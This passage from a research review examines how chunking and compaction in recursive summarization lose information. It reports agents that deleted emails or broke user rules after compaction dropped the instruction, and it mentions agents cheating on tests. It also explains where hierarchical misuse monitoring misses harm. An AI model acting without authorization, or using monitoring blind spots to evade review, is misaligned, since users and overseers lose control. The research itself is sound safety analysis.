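*A Summarization System for Scientific Documents* (2019) compared section-by-section summaries of 24 papers with summaries of about the same length that ignored sections, and people judged both. In one of three tasks, the section-based summary scored higher for 68% of the papers and the other for 22%. The comparison didn't include fixed-length chunks, and the benefit could come from giving every section a share of the summary rather than from avoiding cuts that break links in the text.

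For novels, the closest evidence is still OpenAI's observation about random seeds, which it reported without measurements. Kim and Kim kept scenes whole in their film summarizer but did not test a version with the same number of cuts in worse places.

### How to read the small effects

One interpretation is that placement hardly matters once a program keeps sentences, paragraphs and speakers' turns whole. The meeting results fit this well, since respecting turns helped and looking for topics added nothing. The retrieval results mostly fit too. Moving from fixed windows to sections helped a little, and using the author's sections instead of a model's helped even less. On this view, a summarizer should avoid obviously bad cuts but needn't put much effort into finding perfect ones.

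The other interpretation is that these tests can't detect when a cut breaks the links a summary needs. Lu and colleagues found that in the questions about literary works, the evidence averaged 1.7 sentences in books of more than 5,000 sentences. Most cuts can't separate evidence that short. They therefore wrote questions whose evidence averaged about 20 sentences, which they consider closer to tasks like summarizing.

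They then compared fixed-length chunks with chunks of the same maximum size that respected section breaks. Respecting sections increased the share of evidence found, and the gain was larger when a question needed more of the text. For the literary questions, the share rose from 64.5% to 65.2%. For the new questions, it rose from 74.1% to 77.7% when the evidence came from one section, and from 73.0% to 78.1% when it was spread over several.

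Two details weaken this result. The researchers wrote the new questions from sections they had marked themselves, so the evidence lay within sections by design. This favors cutting at section boundaries, much as stitching favors cutting by topic. The answers also hardly improved, with the largest model's share of correct facts rising from 63.2% to 63.9% for questions about one section.

The first interpretation is probably right about average quality. Nobody has shown that elaborate methods of cutting by topic produce better summaries than simple cuts at paragraph breaks, so anyone building a summarizer has good reason to start with the simple cuts. But average scores can't show whether badly placed cuts cause rare, serious omissions, because BERTScore would barely change if one cut in 50 lost an exception. The harmful cut in the cycling contract falls between two complete sentences, and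 in most contracts it would also fall between two numbered paragraphs, so keeping sentences and paragraphs whole wouldn't have prevented the error.

### What nobody has measured

No published experiment appears to have changed only the chunk boundaries and measured which of the resulting errors human checkers catch. The meeting studies used automatic scores, and the judges of the scientific papers rated quality instead of looking for errors that someone else had missed.

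One likely reason is the time that checking takes. Suppose better cuts reduced the share of unfaithful claims from 10% to 8%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this, researchers would need about 3,200 claims for each set of cuts, even if every claim were independent. Readers judged about that many in total for *FABLES*. At about 24 claims per summary and 11 hours for every five summaries, checking both sets would take nearly 600 hours, and checking claims would still not reveal what the summaries omitted.

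Testing on short contracts would take less work. Koreeda and Manning's 607 non-disclosure agreements already have the evidence for each answer marked. Where an answer needs two neighboring sentences, researchers could cut between them in one version and just after them in the other, as in the cycling contract. If cutting between them raised the share of summaries that lost an exception from 20% to 30%, about 290 contracts per version would be enough to detect the increase. Some people could then check each step separately while others checked the same summary against the full contract. Most of these contracts are about 1,700 words long and take less than ten minutes to read.

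## Giving source text back to the summarizer and the checker

Another remedy keeps the same chunk boundaries but supplies original text again later. The summarizer can use this text when merging summaries, and a checker can use it to judge the result.

### Source passages in the merging step

In ordinary hierarchical merging, the merging step uses only the summaries below it, and OpenAI's labelers judged its output against only those summaries. *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization* (Ou and Lapata, 2025) also gave the merging step passages copied from the source. The program cut each document into chunks of 8,000 tokens. For each chunk, it produced a summary and selected original text about as long as the summary. In the Replace versions, the merging step received only the selected text. In the Support versions, it also received the summaries and used the selected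 text to correct them.

They chose the text in three ways:

- **Extract.** A small program picked up to 20 important sentences from the chunk. It had learned from chunks paired with summaries by a language model.
- **Retrieve.** The program split the chunk into passages of 100 tokens and kept those whose words best matched the chunk's summary.
- **Cite.** The model gave the number of a source passage after each sentence of its summary, and the program kept the passages with the most citations.

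At higher levels the program chose again, but only from text it had already kept.

Ou and Lapata tested all six combinations on 151 sets of US court documents (averaging 156,000 tokens) and 194 recent books (averaging 133,000 tokens). They compared the combinations with ordinary merging, merging with citations but no source text, and a single pass over as much of the document as fit in 128,000 tokens.

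The table gives results for Llama 3.1 70B, the larger of the two models tested. The first score, PRISMA, splits the model's summary and an expert's summary into single facts and measures their overlap as an F1 score. The second, AlignScore, estimates how well the source supports each sentence of the model's summary. Higher scores are better on both.

| Method | Overlap with expert, court | Overlap with expert, books | Support in source, court | Support in source, books |
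|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single pass | 41.5 | 35.2 | 77.6 | 57.9 |
| Ordinary merging | 48.2 | 42.2 | 76.3 | 57.8 |
| Merging with citations | 47.3 | 38.8 | 82.7 | 59.2 |
| Extract, Support | 49.7 | 45.6 | 79.0 | 58.5 |
| Retrieve, Support | 49.8 | 44.3 | 78.8 | 59.3 |
| Cite, Support | 46.8 | 40.8 | 83.9 | 57.0 |
| Extract, Replace | 42.7 | 23.5 | 79.9 | 59.7 |
| Retrieve, Replace | 43.8 | 25.4 | 80.3 | 66.7 |
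| Cite, Replace | 40.6 | 21.8 | 85.8 | 78.4 |

Adding extracted or retrieved text to the summaries raised the overlap with the expert-written summaries by about 1.5 points for court cases and 2 to 3.5 points for books. Replacing the summaries with that text worked very badly for books, although it gave the highest scores for support in the source. Ou and Lapata found that the resulting summaries dwelt on casual dialogue and scene descriptions, so a summary could be accurate and still miss the plot.

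They also manually checked the claims in summaries of one novel. With Extract and Support, 72.7% of the claims were correct, compared with 59.1% for ordinary merging and 48.8% for Extract and Replace. The first two percentages would match 16 and 13 correct claims out of 22, so the gain may be three claims.

### What the merging step can recover

It makes sense to concentrate on merging. For *VeriTrail*, Metropolitansky and Larson regenerated the merged summaries of 22 books from *FABLES* and traced false claims back to the step where they probably began. They attributed 20% to the chunk summaries, 47% to the first round of merging and 32% to the final merge, although an average book had 67 chunk summaries and only about four merges. These percentages are rough because each version of their tracing program located only about 24 errors and a language model made the judgments.

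The model can use the original text to correct some of these errors. If a chunk summary wrongly says that Darcy proposed marriage, the model can fix it using a passage that mentions the dance. The merging step can also bring together sentences that a cut separated. If one selection includes the woman's name and the next includes "She signed it", the model has both in their original wording.

A detail that the chunk summary dropped is harder to recover. In the cycling contract, the second leaf summary covers the payment, the track and the complaints contact, but omits "It lapses on 30 September". Suppose the program selects single sentences. Retrieve searches for the words in that summary, none of which appear in the missing sentence. Cite keeps only the sources of what the summary already contains. Extract doesn't depend on the summary, so it could keep the sentence, but it has learned to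 pick what summaries usually include, and it too has only the second chunk as input. If the program selects 100-token passages instead, the date might be kept by luck because it is next to the payment.

Even then, the model might not use it, because the instructions for Support tell the model to take the gist solely from the summaries and use the source text "for proofreading only". A model that followed these instructions would leave the date out.

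Distant links are also easy to lose because little of the source text reaches the final merge. An average book in this test has 17 chunks, and Retrieve keeps about 1,200 tokens from each, or 15% of the book. If six selections fit into one merge, the final merge has only three, less than 3% of the book. A passage mentioning a clock in the first chapter of a mystery would have to be selected twice before the model reached the solution. A merging step that could search the whole book again, once it had the solution, would avoid this problem, but Ou and Lapata did not test one. Their method therefore helps mainly with facts that the summaries mention but get wrong.

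If the whole source fits in the model's window, a single pass may be the better fix. In *On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization*, Wan, Vig and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o summarize groups of news articles, groups of abstracts, and research papers, with average lengths from about 800 to 7,600 words. An automatic checker rated both hierarchical merging and a running summary less faithful than a single pass in all five collections. The cuts fell between complete articles or sections, so their placement probably wasn't the main cause.

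### Cutting the source for an automatic checker

Many automatic checkers also split the source. AlignScore divides it into windows of about 350 tokens, each ending with a complete sentence. It compares every sentence of the summary with every window, keeps the best score for each sentence, and averages these scores. If the evidence for a sentence is split between two windows, there may be no single window that supports it.

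Zhong and Litman tried to improve this with rhetorical trees, which link the clauses of a text by their role in the argument. They first studied where errors occur in 293 summaries of research papers and government reports, in which annotators had already marked the faulty sentences. Sentences with several linked clauses were more prone to some errors. They made up 79% of the sentences that named the wrong person or thing, compared with 69% of sentences without errors, but only 63% of sentences that were wrongly linked to other sentences.

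The clearer pattern was that errors were more common in supporting detail. Each sentence gets a depth score, which is higher if its main point stays central near the top of the tree, and faulty sentences scored significantly lower.

Zhong and Litman used both patterns to adjust AlignScore's result. If s is the original score of a sentence, between 0 and 1, their two adjustments combine into

s* = s^[(1 + x̄ − x)(1 + αh)],

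where x is the sentence's depth score, x̄ is the average depth score in the summary, h is the height of the sentence's own part of the tree, and α is a constant they set to 1. Suppose two sentences both score 0.80 and x̄ is 0.7. A simple, central sentence with x = 0.9 and h = 0 has an exponent of 0.8, which raises its score to 0.84. A more complex supporting sentence with x = 0.5 and h = 1 has an exponent of 1.2 × 2 = 2.4, which lowers its score to 0.59. This adjustment makes the checker more suspicious of sentences that tend to be wrong, but it supplies no missing context.

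The other change does affect context. A parser builds a tree for the source, and the program cuts where the top of the tree divides. In one example, a document of 688 units divides after unit 648, and the larger part divides again after unit 325. The first-level version makes only the first cut, while the second-level version makes both. The program divides any segment that is still too long into ordinary windows, so length still determines most of the cuts in a long document.

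In a government report on ship safety, the ordinary windows separated a sentence about a sample of 12 safety plans from the next sentence, which began to explain how the investigators had chosen the plans. The new method kept the two sentences together.

The table shows how well each version told faithful summaries from unfaithful ones. AUC is the percentage chance that a randomly chosen faithful summary outscores a randomly chosen unfaithful one, so guessing gives 50. MiniCheck, a second checker, normally uses windows of 500 tokens. The first column of scores averages five collections, including the research papers shown separately in the second.

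| Checker | How it cuts the source | Five collections | Research papers | Legal opinions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore | Fixed windows | 65.8 | 77.5 | 73.5 |
| AlignScore | First level of the tree | 67.5 | 79.5 | 59.4 |
| AlignScore | First level, with weighting | 67.9 | 82.8 | 59.8 |
| MiniCheck | Fixed windows | 68.0 | 78.7 | 61.1 |
| MiniCheck | First level of the tree | 68.4 | 85.2 | 69.0 |
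| MiniCheck | First level, with weighting | 67.3 | 86.3 | 72.6 |

Cutting along the tree raised AlignScore's result by an average of 1.7 points and MiniCheck's by 0.4. Cutting at the second level as well removed AlignScore's gain. On the legal opinions, the first-level cuts lowered AlignScore's result by 14 points but raised MiniCheck's by 8. That test included only 50 summaries, so chance may explain much of both changes. Zhong and Litman also did not try the same number of extra cuts in random places, which would have shown whether the tree itself caused the gains.

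### Fixed lengths against natural boundaries

Wan and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. They had GPT-4o check each summary sentence against each piece of the source and used the best result, much as AlignScore does. In an appendix, they compared splitting the source at fixed lengths with splitting it at natural boundaries (between articles or sections). The table shows the average balanced accuracy for six collections. Guessing would score 50.

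| What the checker received | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| The whole text at once | 59.4 |
| Chunks of 1,024 tokens | 59.6 |
| Chunks of 2,048 tokens | 53.7 |
| Chunks of 4,096 tokens | 49.6 |
| Chunks of 8,192 tokens | 51.0 |
| Natural boundaries, as printed in the appendix | 52.8 |
| Natural boundaries, calculated from the main GPT-4o results | 58.3 |

Natural boundaries probably scored 1.3 points lower than chunks of 1,024 tokens, although the printed gap is almost seven points. The printed row for natural boundaries is probably a copying error, because its figures match those that Wan and colleagues report elsewhere for Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model. The smaller gap comes from their main results for GPT-4o, which average 58.3 on the same six collections.

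A gap that small means little here. Three of their collections have no marked divisions, so the natural-boundary method apparently gave GPT-4o the whole text in one piece, as the whole-text method did. The two methods' scores on these collections still differed by 1.6 to 3.9 points.

The poor results for larger chunks are also doubtful. One collection consists of meeting transcripts that average about 1,250 words, so most of them should fit whole in a chunk of 8,192 tokens. The score should then be close to the 64.3 for the whole text, but it was 50.0, so something besides chunk size must have differed.

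The two studies can both be right because they changed different things. Zhong and Litman moved some of the cuts but kept an upper limit on length. Wan and colleagues let the length vary with the document, and pieces averaged about 390 words in chemistry papers and 860 in papers from another collection. A long section keeps related sentences together but includes text the checker doesn't need. A short window has less to distract the checker and does no harm if the evidence is a single sentence. Leaving the source uncut also causes problems. When Wan and colleagues gave GPT-4o the whole text but rearranged its parts, accuracy changed by up to 7.8 points. Cutting at natural breaks and then dividing any long section is a sensible compromise, though neither study shows that it works much better than plain short windows.

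### Following a claim down the tree

A checker can also use the tree of summaries to find the right part of the source. Metropolitansky and Larson's program takes one claim from the final summary and selects sentences from the summaries one level down that support or contradict it. A language model gives a verdict, and the program then repeats the search one level lower. Depending on the setting, it either stops as soon as a level fails to support the claim or always continues to the original text of the book.

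They tested both settings on 734 claims, of which people had judged 14% to be unsupported.

| Method | Unsupported claims caught | Flagged claims that were unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| Trace the claim, stop at the first failure | 87% | 44% |
| Trace the claim all the way to the book | 71% | 76% |
| Check against the 15 most similar chunks | 70% | 40% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro with the whole book | 31% | 34% |
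| GPT-4.1 Mini with the whole book | 18% | 68% |

Stopping early, which resembles a node-level check at the top of the tree, caught the most errors but also rejected 17% of the true claims. Continuing to the book reduced that to 4% but missed more errors. The two models that read whole books date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do much better.

The program's mistakes show what a human checker might need too. In a set of news articles, it found the sentence about a region where Nike's clothing sales had fallen but left out the heading "NORTH AMERICA" several lines above, so it rejected a true claim about North America. It also rejected the claim that the novel *Weyward* tells the connected stories of three women, because the connections are subtle and scattered through the book. A few more lines of context would have fixed the first mistake but not the second.

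### Links from the summary to the source

Links help people notice false statements, at least in short texts. In *Traceable Text*, Kambhamettu, Flores and Head (2024) tested summaries of doctors' notes shown beside the notes. When a reader pointed at a phrase in the summary, the program highlighted the matching passage in the note. Twenty people answered questions about summaries that contained real GPT-4 errors, half the time with the links and half without.

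With the links, they answered 70% of these questions correctly, compared with 12.5% without, and took 1.8 minutes per question instead of 2.9. Both versions included the complete note, so the links helped by directing readers to the right passage. Readers were about equally confident with and without the links, so their confidence did not indicate whether they had been misled. When the summaries contained no errors, readers answered 90% of questions correctly with the links and 75% without, but this difference was not statistically significant.

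A typical note was only about 300 words long, and nobody had cut it into chunks. For a summary of a novel, the program would first have to find the right page. Medical experts judged 129 of 159 links completely correct, 18 slightly off in meaning and 12 wrong. Kambhamettu and colleagues warn that a wrong link could make a false claim look supported, and that links could discourage people from reading the rest of the source.

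The study tested contradictions and unsupported additions, but not omissions. The program could also reveal omissions, because holding down a key highlights every source passage that the summary covers. In the cycling contract, the sentence with the end date would stay unmarked, and a reader might ask why. The feature would be of little use for a novel, where almost every sentence would be unmarked.

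### Text from both sides of a cut

A checker who follows a link also needs the text around the linked sentence. *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* (2025) describes a way to provide this text to automatic checkers, and the same method would also suit people. For each summary sentence, a program finds the most similar sentences in the source and gives the checker each one with a fixed number of sentences before and after it. The checker scores the summary sentence against each excerpt and keeps the best score.

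According to the merged summary of the cycling contract, the club may ride across the lower field. The first sentence of the source is the most similar to this claim. An excerpt with three sentences of context on each side ends just before the end date. With four, it includes "It lapses on 30 September", so the checker can tell that the summary left this out. The program must take the excerpt from the uncut source, because an excerpt that stopped at the chunk boundary would leave out the same sentence again.

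A checker could also read the source text around each cut. A 100,000-word novel split into 66 chunks has 65 cuts, so reading 100 words on each side of every cut means reading 13,000 words. At the speed OpenAI's labelers read single leaves, that would take a little over an hour, compared with about nine hours for the whole novel. The checker could look for pronouns, conditions and scene changes that depend on text across the cut, then see whether the summaries handled them correctly. This would catch many placement effects but few partition effects.

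### Questions that span chunks

When related passages are far apart, a checker needs questions that don't start from the summary. For a contract, the checker might ask who holds each permission, what limits it and when it ends. If a sixty-page contract grants a permission on page 2 and ends it on page 50, the last question gives the checker a reason to look beyond page 2. The retrieval systems described earlier could help by returning both pages together. The checker would answer from the source before comparing those answers with the summary.

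A fixed list works best when documents of one kind raise the same issues. Koreeda and Manning, for example, used the same 17 statements for every non-disclosure agreement. Novels have no such list, but the ending can suggest questions about earlier chapters, such as who had touched the clock. Comparing every pair of chunks instead would take 2,145 comparisons for a 66-chunk novel and could still miss a resentment that builds over forty scenes.

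No published study appears to have tested either the excerpts around cuts or these questions with people checking recursive summaries. A first test could use contracts in which an exception or end date falls in a different chunk from the permission it limits. Three groups would check the same summaries. One would have links to the source, another would have links and the text around each cut, and the third would have links and a list of questions. The researchers could then compare how many of the missing exceptions each group found and how long it took.

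## Summaries of AI agents' work

AI agents now routinely use recursive summarization. An agent is a language model that carries out a task in many steps, using tools to search the web, edit files or send email. Its context window has to hold the user's instructions, the model's reasoning and the result of every step. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) studies tasks on which a single run can produce several hundred thousand tokens, more than many models can take in. When the window is nearly full, the software that runs the agent has a model summarize the work so far, deletes the history, and continues from the summary. Developers call this compaction.

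On a long task, an agent's history is summarized many times. Each summary condenses the previous one and everything that has happened since, like the running summaries of books that Chang and colleagues tested. Unlike a reader who can check a novel's summary against the novel, an agent normally continues without the history that was summarized.

### What triggers a compaction

Most agents compact at a token limit. Anthropic's *Compaction* documents a service with a default limit of 150,000 tokens, though developers can choose any limit from 50,000 up. Docker's agents compact at 90% of the context window by default, as do agents in Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's software for testing models. These rules apply whether the agent has just finished a subtask or is halfway through one, much as a simple program cuts a novel every 2,048 tokens, wherever that falls in the text.

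A newer option, described in Anthropic's *Compaction overview*, lets the developer's application request a summary at any point. An application could therefore request one at the end of a subtask, but the developer has to build that in.

With the newer option, the application can also keep the last few turns word for word, so the summary covers only older material. With the token limit, Anthropic's service drops everything before the summary unless the application pauses to put recent messages back. Keeping recent turns protects links close to the cut, but not an instruction in the user's first message, which is the oldest text in the window.

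Whether that instruction survives depends on the summary. Anthropic's default prompt, in the earlier documentation, calls for anything helpful, "including the state, next steps, learnings etc.", but doesn't mention rules or limits. OpenAI's prompt for its coding agent, Codex, does call for constraints and user preferences, according to *Persistent Context Graphs for Efficient Memory Compaction in LLM Agents* (2026), which reproduces the prompt.

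### How an instruction disappears

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, followed one instruction through a compaction. In a typical failure, these steps occurred:

1. A user asks an agent to review an inbox and suggest emails to delete, adding "Don't act until I tell you to."
2. The agent reads the emails and deletes nothing.
3. The context passes 100,000 tokens. The model writes a summary that describes the task as deleting promotional and spam emails and omits the instruction to wait.
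4. The user sends a short message such as "continue", which doesn't authorize any deletion.
5. The agent deletes ten emails.

Across 100 sessions, the agent never deleted an email before compaction, but it deleted emails in 30 of them afterwards. Only 25 of the 100 summaries included the instruction. The agent deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions whose summaries omitted it (about 37%), compared with 2 of the 25 whose summaries included it (8%).

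When the user repeated the instruction right after the compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions. The summary had changed the task from suggesting deletions to deleting emails, and repeating the missing instruction apparently didn't always undo that.

This is the same problem as in the cycling contract, except that here an agent acts on the summary. The harm is mostly a partition effect. The instruction applied to the whole session, so no matter when the compaction happened, some of the actions the instruction governed would come after it.

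### Testing whether the missing rule is the cause

*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested whether agents forget rules because the session is long or because its history has been compacted. Each of nine tasks began with a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company, and ended with a request that would break it. Seven models never broke the rules when they had the full history, but broke them 30% of the time after one compaction.

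In 81 of these episodes, three language models judged whether the rule had survived. It had survived in 18, and none of the agents in those episodes broke it. In the other 63, the agents broke it 40% of the time. That is close to the 47% that Chen found for agents that had never received a rule, although the two figures cover different sets of models.

Chen also edited the summaries directly. The model GLM-5.1 broke the rule in 60% of cases when the summary left it out, but never when Chen put it back into the same summary. Because nothing else in the summary had changed, this is much stronger evidence than a comparison between sessions.

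The choice of summarizer mattered more than the choice of agent. Three agents broke the rules 7% to 13% of the time with summaries by GLM-5.1, and 33% to 93% of the time with summaries by DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

These rates partly reflect Chen's deliberately short summaries. Cutting the limit from 300 words to 15 lowered the share of rules that survived from 88% to 23%. The location of the rules also mattered. Violations rose by 50 percentage points when the rules were given as user instructions, but did not rise when the same rules were in the system message, a block of the developer's instructions that many programs leave out of compaction.

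### How much repeated compaction loses

Estimates of how many instructions survive summarization vary widely. Wang and colleagues placed an instruction in the first message of histories about 100,000 tokens long, and their compaction methods kept 17% of the instructions on average. In 44 real coding sessions, Salle and colleagues found that the next summary kept about 81% of the 269 constraints users had given.

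Several differences could explain the gap. Two of the methods that Wang and colleagues tested delete text instead of summarizing it, and most of the others used fairly small models. Their instruction always came at the start, while real users give constraints throughout a session. Many of the histories were also separate conversations stitched together. Histories in the set built from ordinary chats averaged 128 conversations each, so a summarizer could reasonably treat an instruction from the first as lapsed. But stitching can't be the whole reason, because retention was also low for research sessions that the team had not stitched together.

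In the real sessions, summaries lost 6% of the requirements for what to build, 36% of the instructions about how to work, and 37% of the constraints on what the agent should do or touch. Salle and colleagues suggest that a model's summary keeps what the model needs to continue the task, and it can continue without the constraints. They explicitly asked for constraints in their prompt, but the summaries still lost many of them.

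An agent's summaries can lose more of its instructions as compactions accumulate. In one set of tasks, an agent had to rebuild a program. It was not allowed to copy the original, use the internet or wrap the original in new code, and these three rules appeared only in the first message. On average, 0.92 of the three rules were missing from the first summary, 1.93 from the tenth and 2.65 from the thirtieth.

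The first compaction removed 31% of the rules. If each later compaction had removed the same share of the remaining rules, fewer than 3% would have survived ten compactions, but about 36% did. Rules that reach the first summary may tend to get copied into later ones. The average also combines very different models. Summaries by Claude Opus 4.6 were missing an average of 0.51 rules, and those by GPT-5.3-Codex were missing 2.73. The figures for later compactions may come mainly from models that compact often, so they don't show how quickly any one model loses rules.

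Summaries also lose facts. In *What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026), an agent collected twelve facts from a long document while repeatedly summarizing its memory. At the end it recalled 33% to 56% of them, compared with about 95% when it could search for the original text.

Saving the original text helps less when nothing prompts the agent to look for it. Salle and colleagues had agents write their full history to a file before each compaction, but the agents' scores didn't improve. The test with twelve facts ended with questions about them, but an agent that has lost an instruction gets no such question. *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026) argues that an agent that doesn't know what is missing has little reason to search for it.

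### Lost reasons and unsupported conclusions

Researchers have measured the loss of reasons for decisions much less directly. Salle and colleagues removed the model's recorded reasoning before it wrote each summary. On tasks to reproduce AI research papers, GPT-5.4's score fell from 0.59 to 0.43, but Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex had no comparable drop. They used only three papers, with two runs each, so the difference between models could be partly chance.

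A summary can also present a guess as a fact. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) points out that an agent can't tell which entries in its summary came from its surroundings and which the summarizer inferred. In 29 of 35 failed runs, the agent caused the failure by carrying out a specific entry in the summary. This count shows how directly a mistaken entry could turn into an action, but it doesn't show that those entries were wrong, since successful agents presumably follow their summaries too.

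### Why test scores can hide the loss

None of this necessarily lowers an agent's score. Salle and colleagues found no clear change in Claude Opus 4.6's or GPT-5.4's scores between compacting at 160,000 tokens and at 380,000, even though the lower limit caused many more compactions. They attribute this to the agents' files. An agent that forgets what it has built can read its own code, but it can't learn from the code that the user banned internet access.

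The agents that cheated in these tests had started before their first compaction, so the missing rules don't explain why they began.

Other tests show a clear drop. *CompAct-Bench* (2026) used tasks in search, coding and office work that an agent reliably completed before compaction. Afterwards, the agent completed 46.0% to 68.5% of them, depending on which model wrote the summary.

One remedy is to store instructions outside the summary. Wang and colleagues had a small model read only the user's messages and copy any standing instruction to a separate list, which the software attached after compaction. The list contained over 90% of the instructions, and models then followed them in 93% to 96% of tests. The method works because a model can recognize an instruction when it first appears, unlike a clue in a mystery novel.

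### Cutting at a limit or at the end of a subtask

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of cut directly in *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents*. At regular intervals, their software had the model check a short list of conditions and quote its own work as evidence. The model compacted if it had resolved a subtask or was close to an answer, and waited if it was stuck or in the middle of a derivation.

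The table shows the percentage of questions that three search agents answered correctly, averaged over three collections of difficult questions.

| Model | No compaction | At 30% of the window | When the conditions were met |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 36.6 | 41.5 | 46.4 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 54.6 | 59.3 | 63.9 |
| MiMo-V2-Flash | 48.9 | 54.7 | 59.2 |

Choosing when to compact added four to five points over compacting at a fixed limit. In one example, an agent needed four facts to work out that the answer was "Medusa mushroom". Compacting at a fixed interval erased facts the agent had already verified, and it guessed "morel mushroom". When the conditions determined the timing, each compaction came just after the agent had confirmed a fact, and the agent kept all four.

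Placement may explain this result, but the comparison also changed the amount of text in each compaction, and probably the number of compactions, because the model usually compacted well before reaching 30% of its window. A stricter test would hold both constant and change only when compaction happens, like the test with shuffled chunk lengths described earlier.

In a useful control by Li and colleagues, GLM-4.7-Flash could compact at any time but was not given the list of conditions. Its average fell to 41.0%, no better than with the fixed limit, so flexible timing was not enough by itself.

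Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Does an Agent's History Tell You When Compaction Will Hurt?*, give a reason to expect smaller gains. They used records of 590 compactions. For each one, other researchers had replayed the agent's next few actions from the same state, with the context from before the compaction and with the new summary. In 344 cases (58%), the summary led to more errors or repeated steps. In one case, the summary described variables that no longer existed, and most of the replays failed when the agent tried to use them.

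Pakhomov and Nijkamp then tried to predict the harmful compactions from what the agent had done beforehand. Given one harmful and one harmless compaction, their best method correctly identified the harmful one 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Even a second set of replays from the same points identified it only 72% of the time, so chance strongly influenced which compactions appeared harmful.

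The agent had a window of only 4,096 tokens, and the records didn't include the order of its earlier actions, which might have shown when it finished a subtask. The result therefore doesn't contradict Li and colleagues, who also gave the model its full context when it decided. Compacting between subtasks probably helps an agent keep partial results. It should help much less with keeping a rule like "don't act until I tell you to", because that rule applies to every subtask.

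### Summaries for people who monitor AI use

Companies also summarize what AI systems do so that people can look for misuse. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, by Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, described in February 2025 how Anthropic monitored a feature that lets its model, Claude, operate a computer.

The system summarizes at two levels. A model first summarizes a single interaction in a few hundred tokens, though the interaction may contain hundreds of thousands of tokens of text and images. This summary records what the user wanted and any effects in the real world. A model then reads hundreds of these summaries, usually from a single user, and writes a report that describes the overall pattern, analyzes possible harm, and cites representative interactions.

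Sumers and colleagues wanted the second level because some harm is visible only across many interactions. A user who has Claude click a button on a website once might be testing the site, but one who does this thousands of times might be running a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks. A program that judges interactions one at a time would have no basis for flagging any of them.

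The cuts here fall between complete interactions, which are natural boundaries. The click farm is still a pure partition effect, because the evidence for it is the similarity between interactions. The second level can detect it only if the first-level summaries keep the details that repeat, such as the advertisement's address.

Anthropic's staff compared first-level summaries with the original interactions. They judged 96% of the summaries accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, to decide whether there was harm, including summaries with minor faults. But they checked each summary separately, and a rater who looks at a single click may not realize that the address of the advertisement matters.

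If 2% of summaries leave out something important, the effect depends on the kind of harm. Among 300 interactions, that would be about six summaries. A click farm would still be obvious from the other 294, but a single dangerous request could be among the six. For a click farm, the greater risk is that every summary omits the same detail.

The summarizer's instructions help it choose what to keep by describing kinds of harm to look for. In the test with questions about books, OpenAI's model similarly kept far more of the answers when it had the questions from the start. Anthropic also instructs the model to flag clearly harmful behavior outside the description, and it flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, which the description had not covered.

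Sumers and colleagues call the quality of the second-level reports "harder to measure" and give no percentages for it. Reviewers read each report first. If they agreed it indicated a possible violation, they read the interactions it cited and a random sample of others. The team found the reports highly reliable in practice and used the reviewers' judgments to measure and improve the system's harm ratings.

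This procedure is good at exposing false alarms, since a reviewer who opens the cited interactions will soon notice if they are harmless. It is less suited to finding missed harm, because a reviewer who sees a report of routine website testing has no reason to read further and would not discover an error in it.

Someone who reads only the top report can judge whether the behavior it describes would break the rules and whether its parts contradict each other, but not whether the behavior took place, whether the cited interactions are typical, or what the report left out. Someone who read in such a report that Wang and colleagues' agent had cleared out promotional emails would need the user's first message to know that anything had gone wrong.

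Reviewers could fill part of this gap by reading a random sample of interactions even when the report looks harmless. Suppose a user has 300 interactions and a reviewer reads 20. If 30 of the 300 are harmful, the sample has about an 89% chance of including at least one. If only one is harmful, the chance is about 7%. A sample from a click farm would almost certainly include some of the clicks, but the reviewer would have to compare them to notice the fraud.
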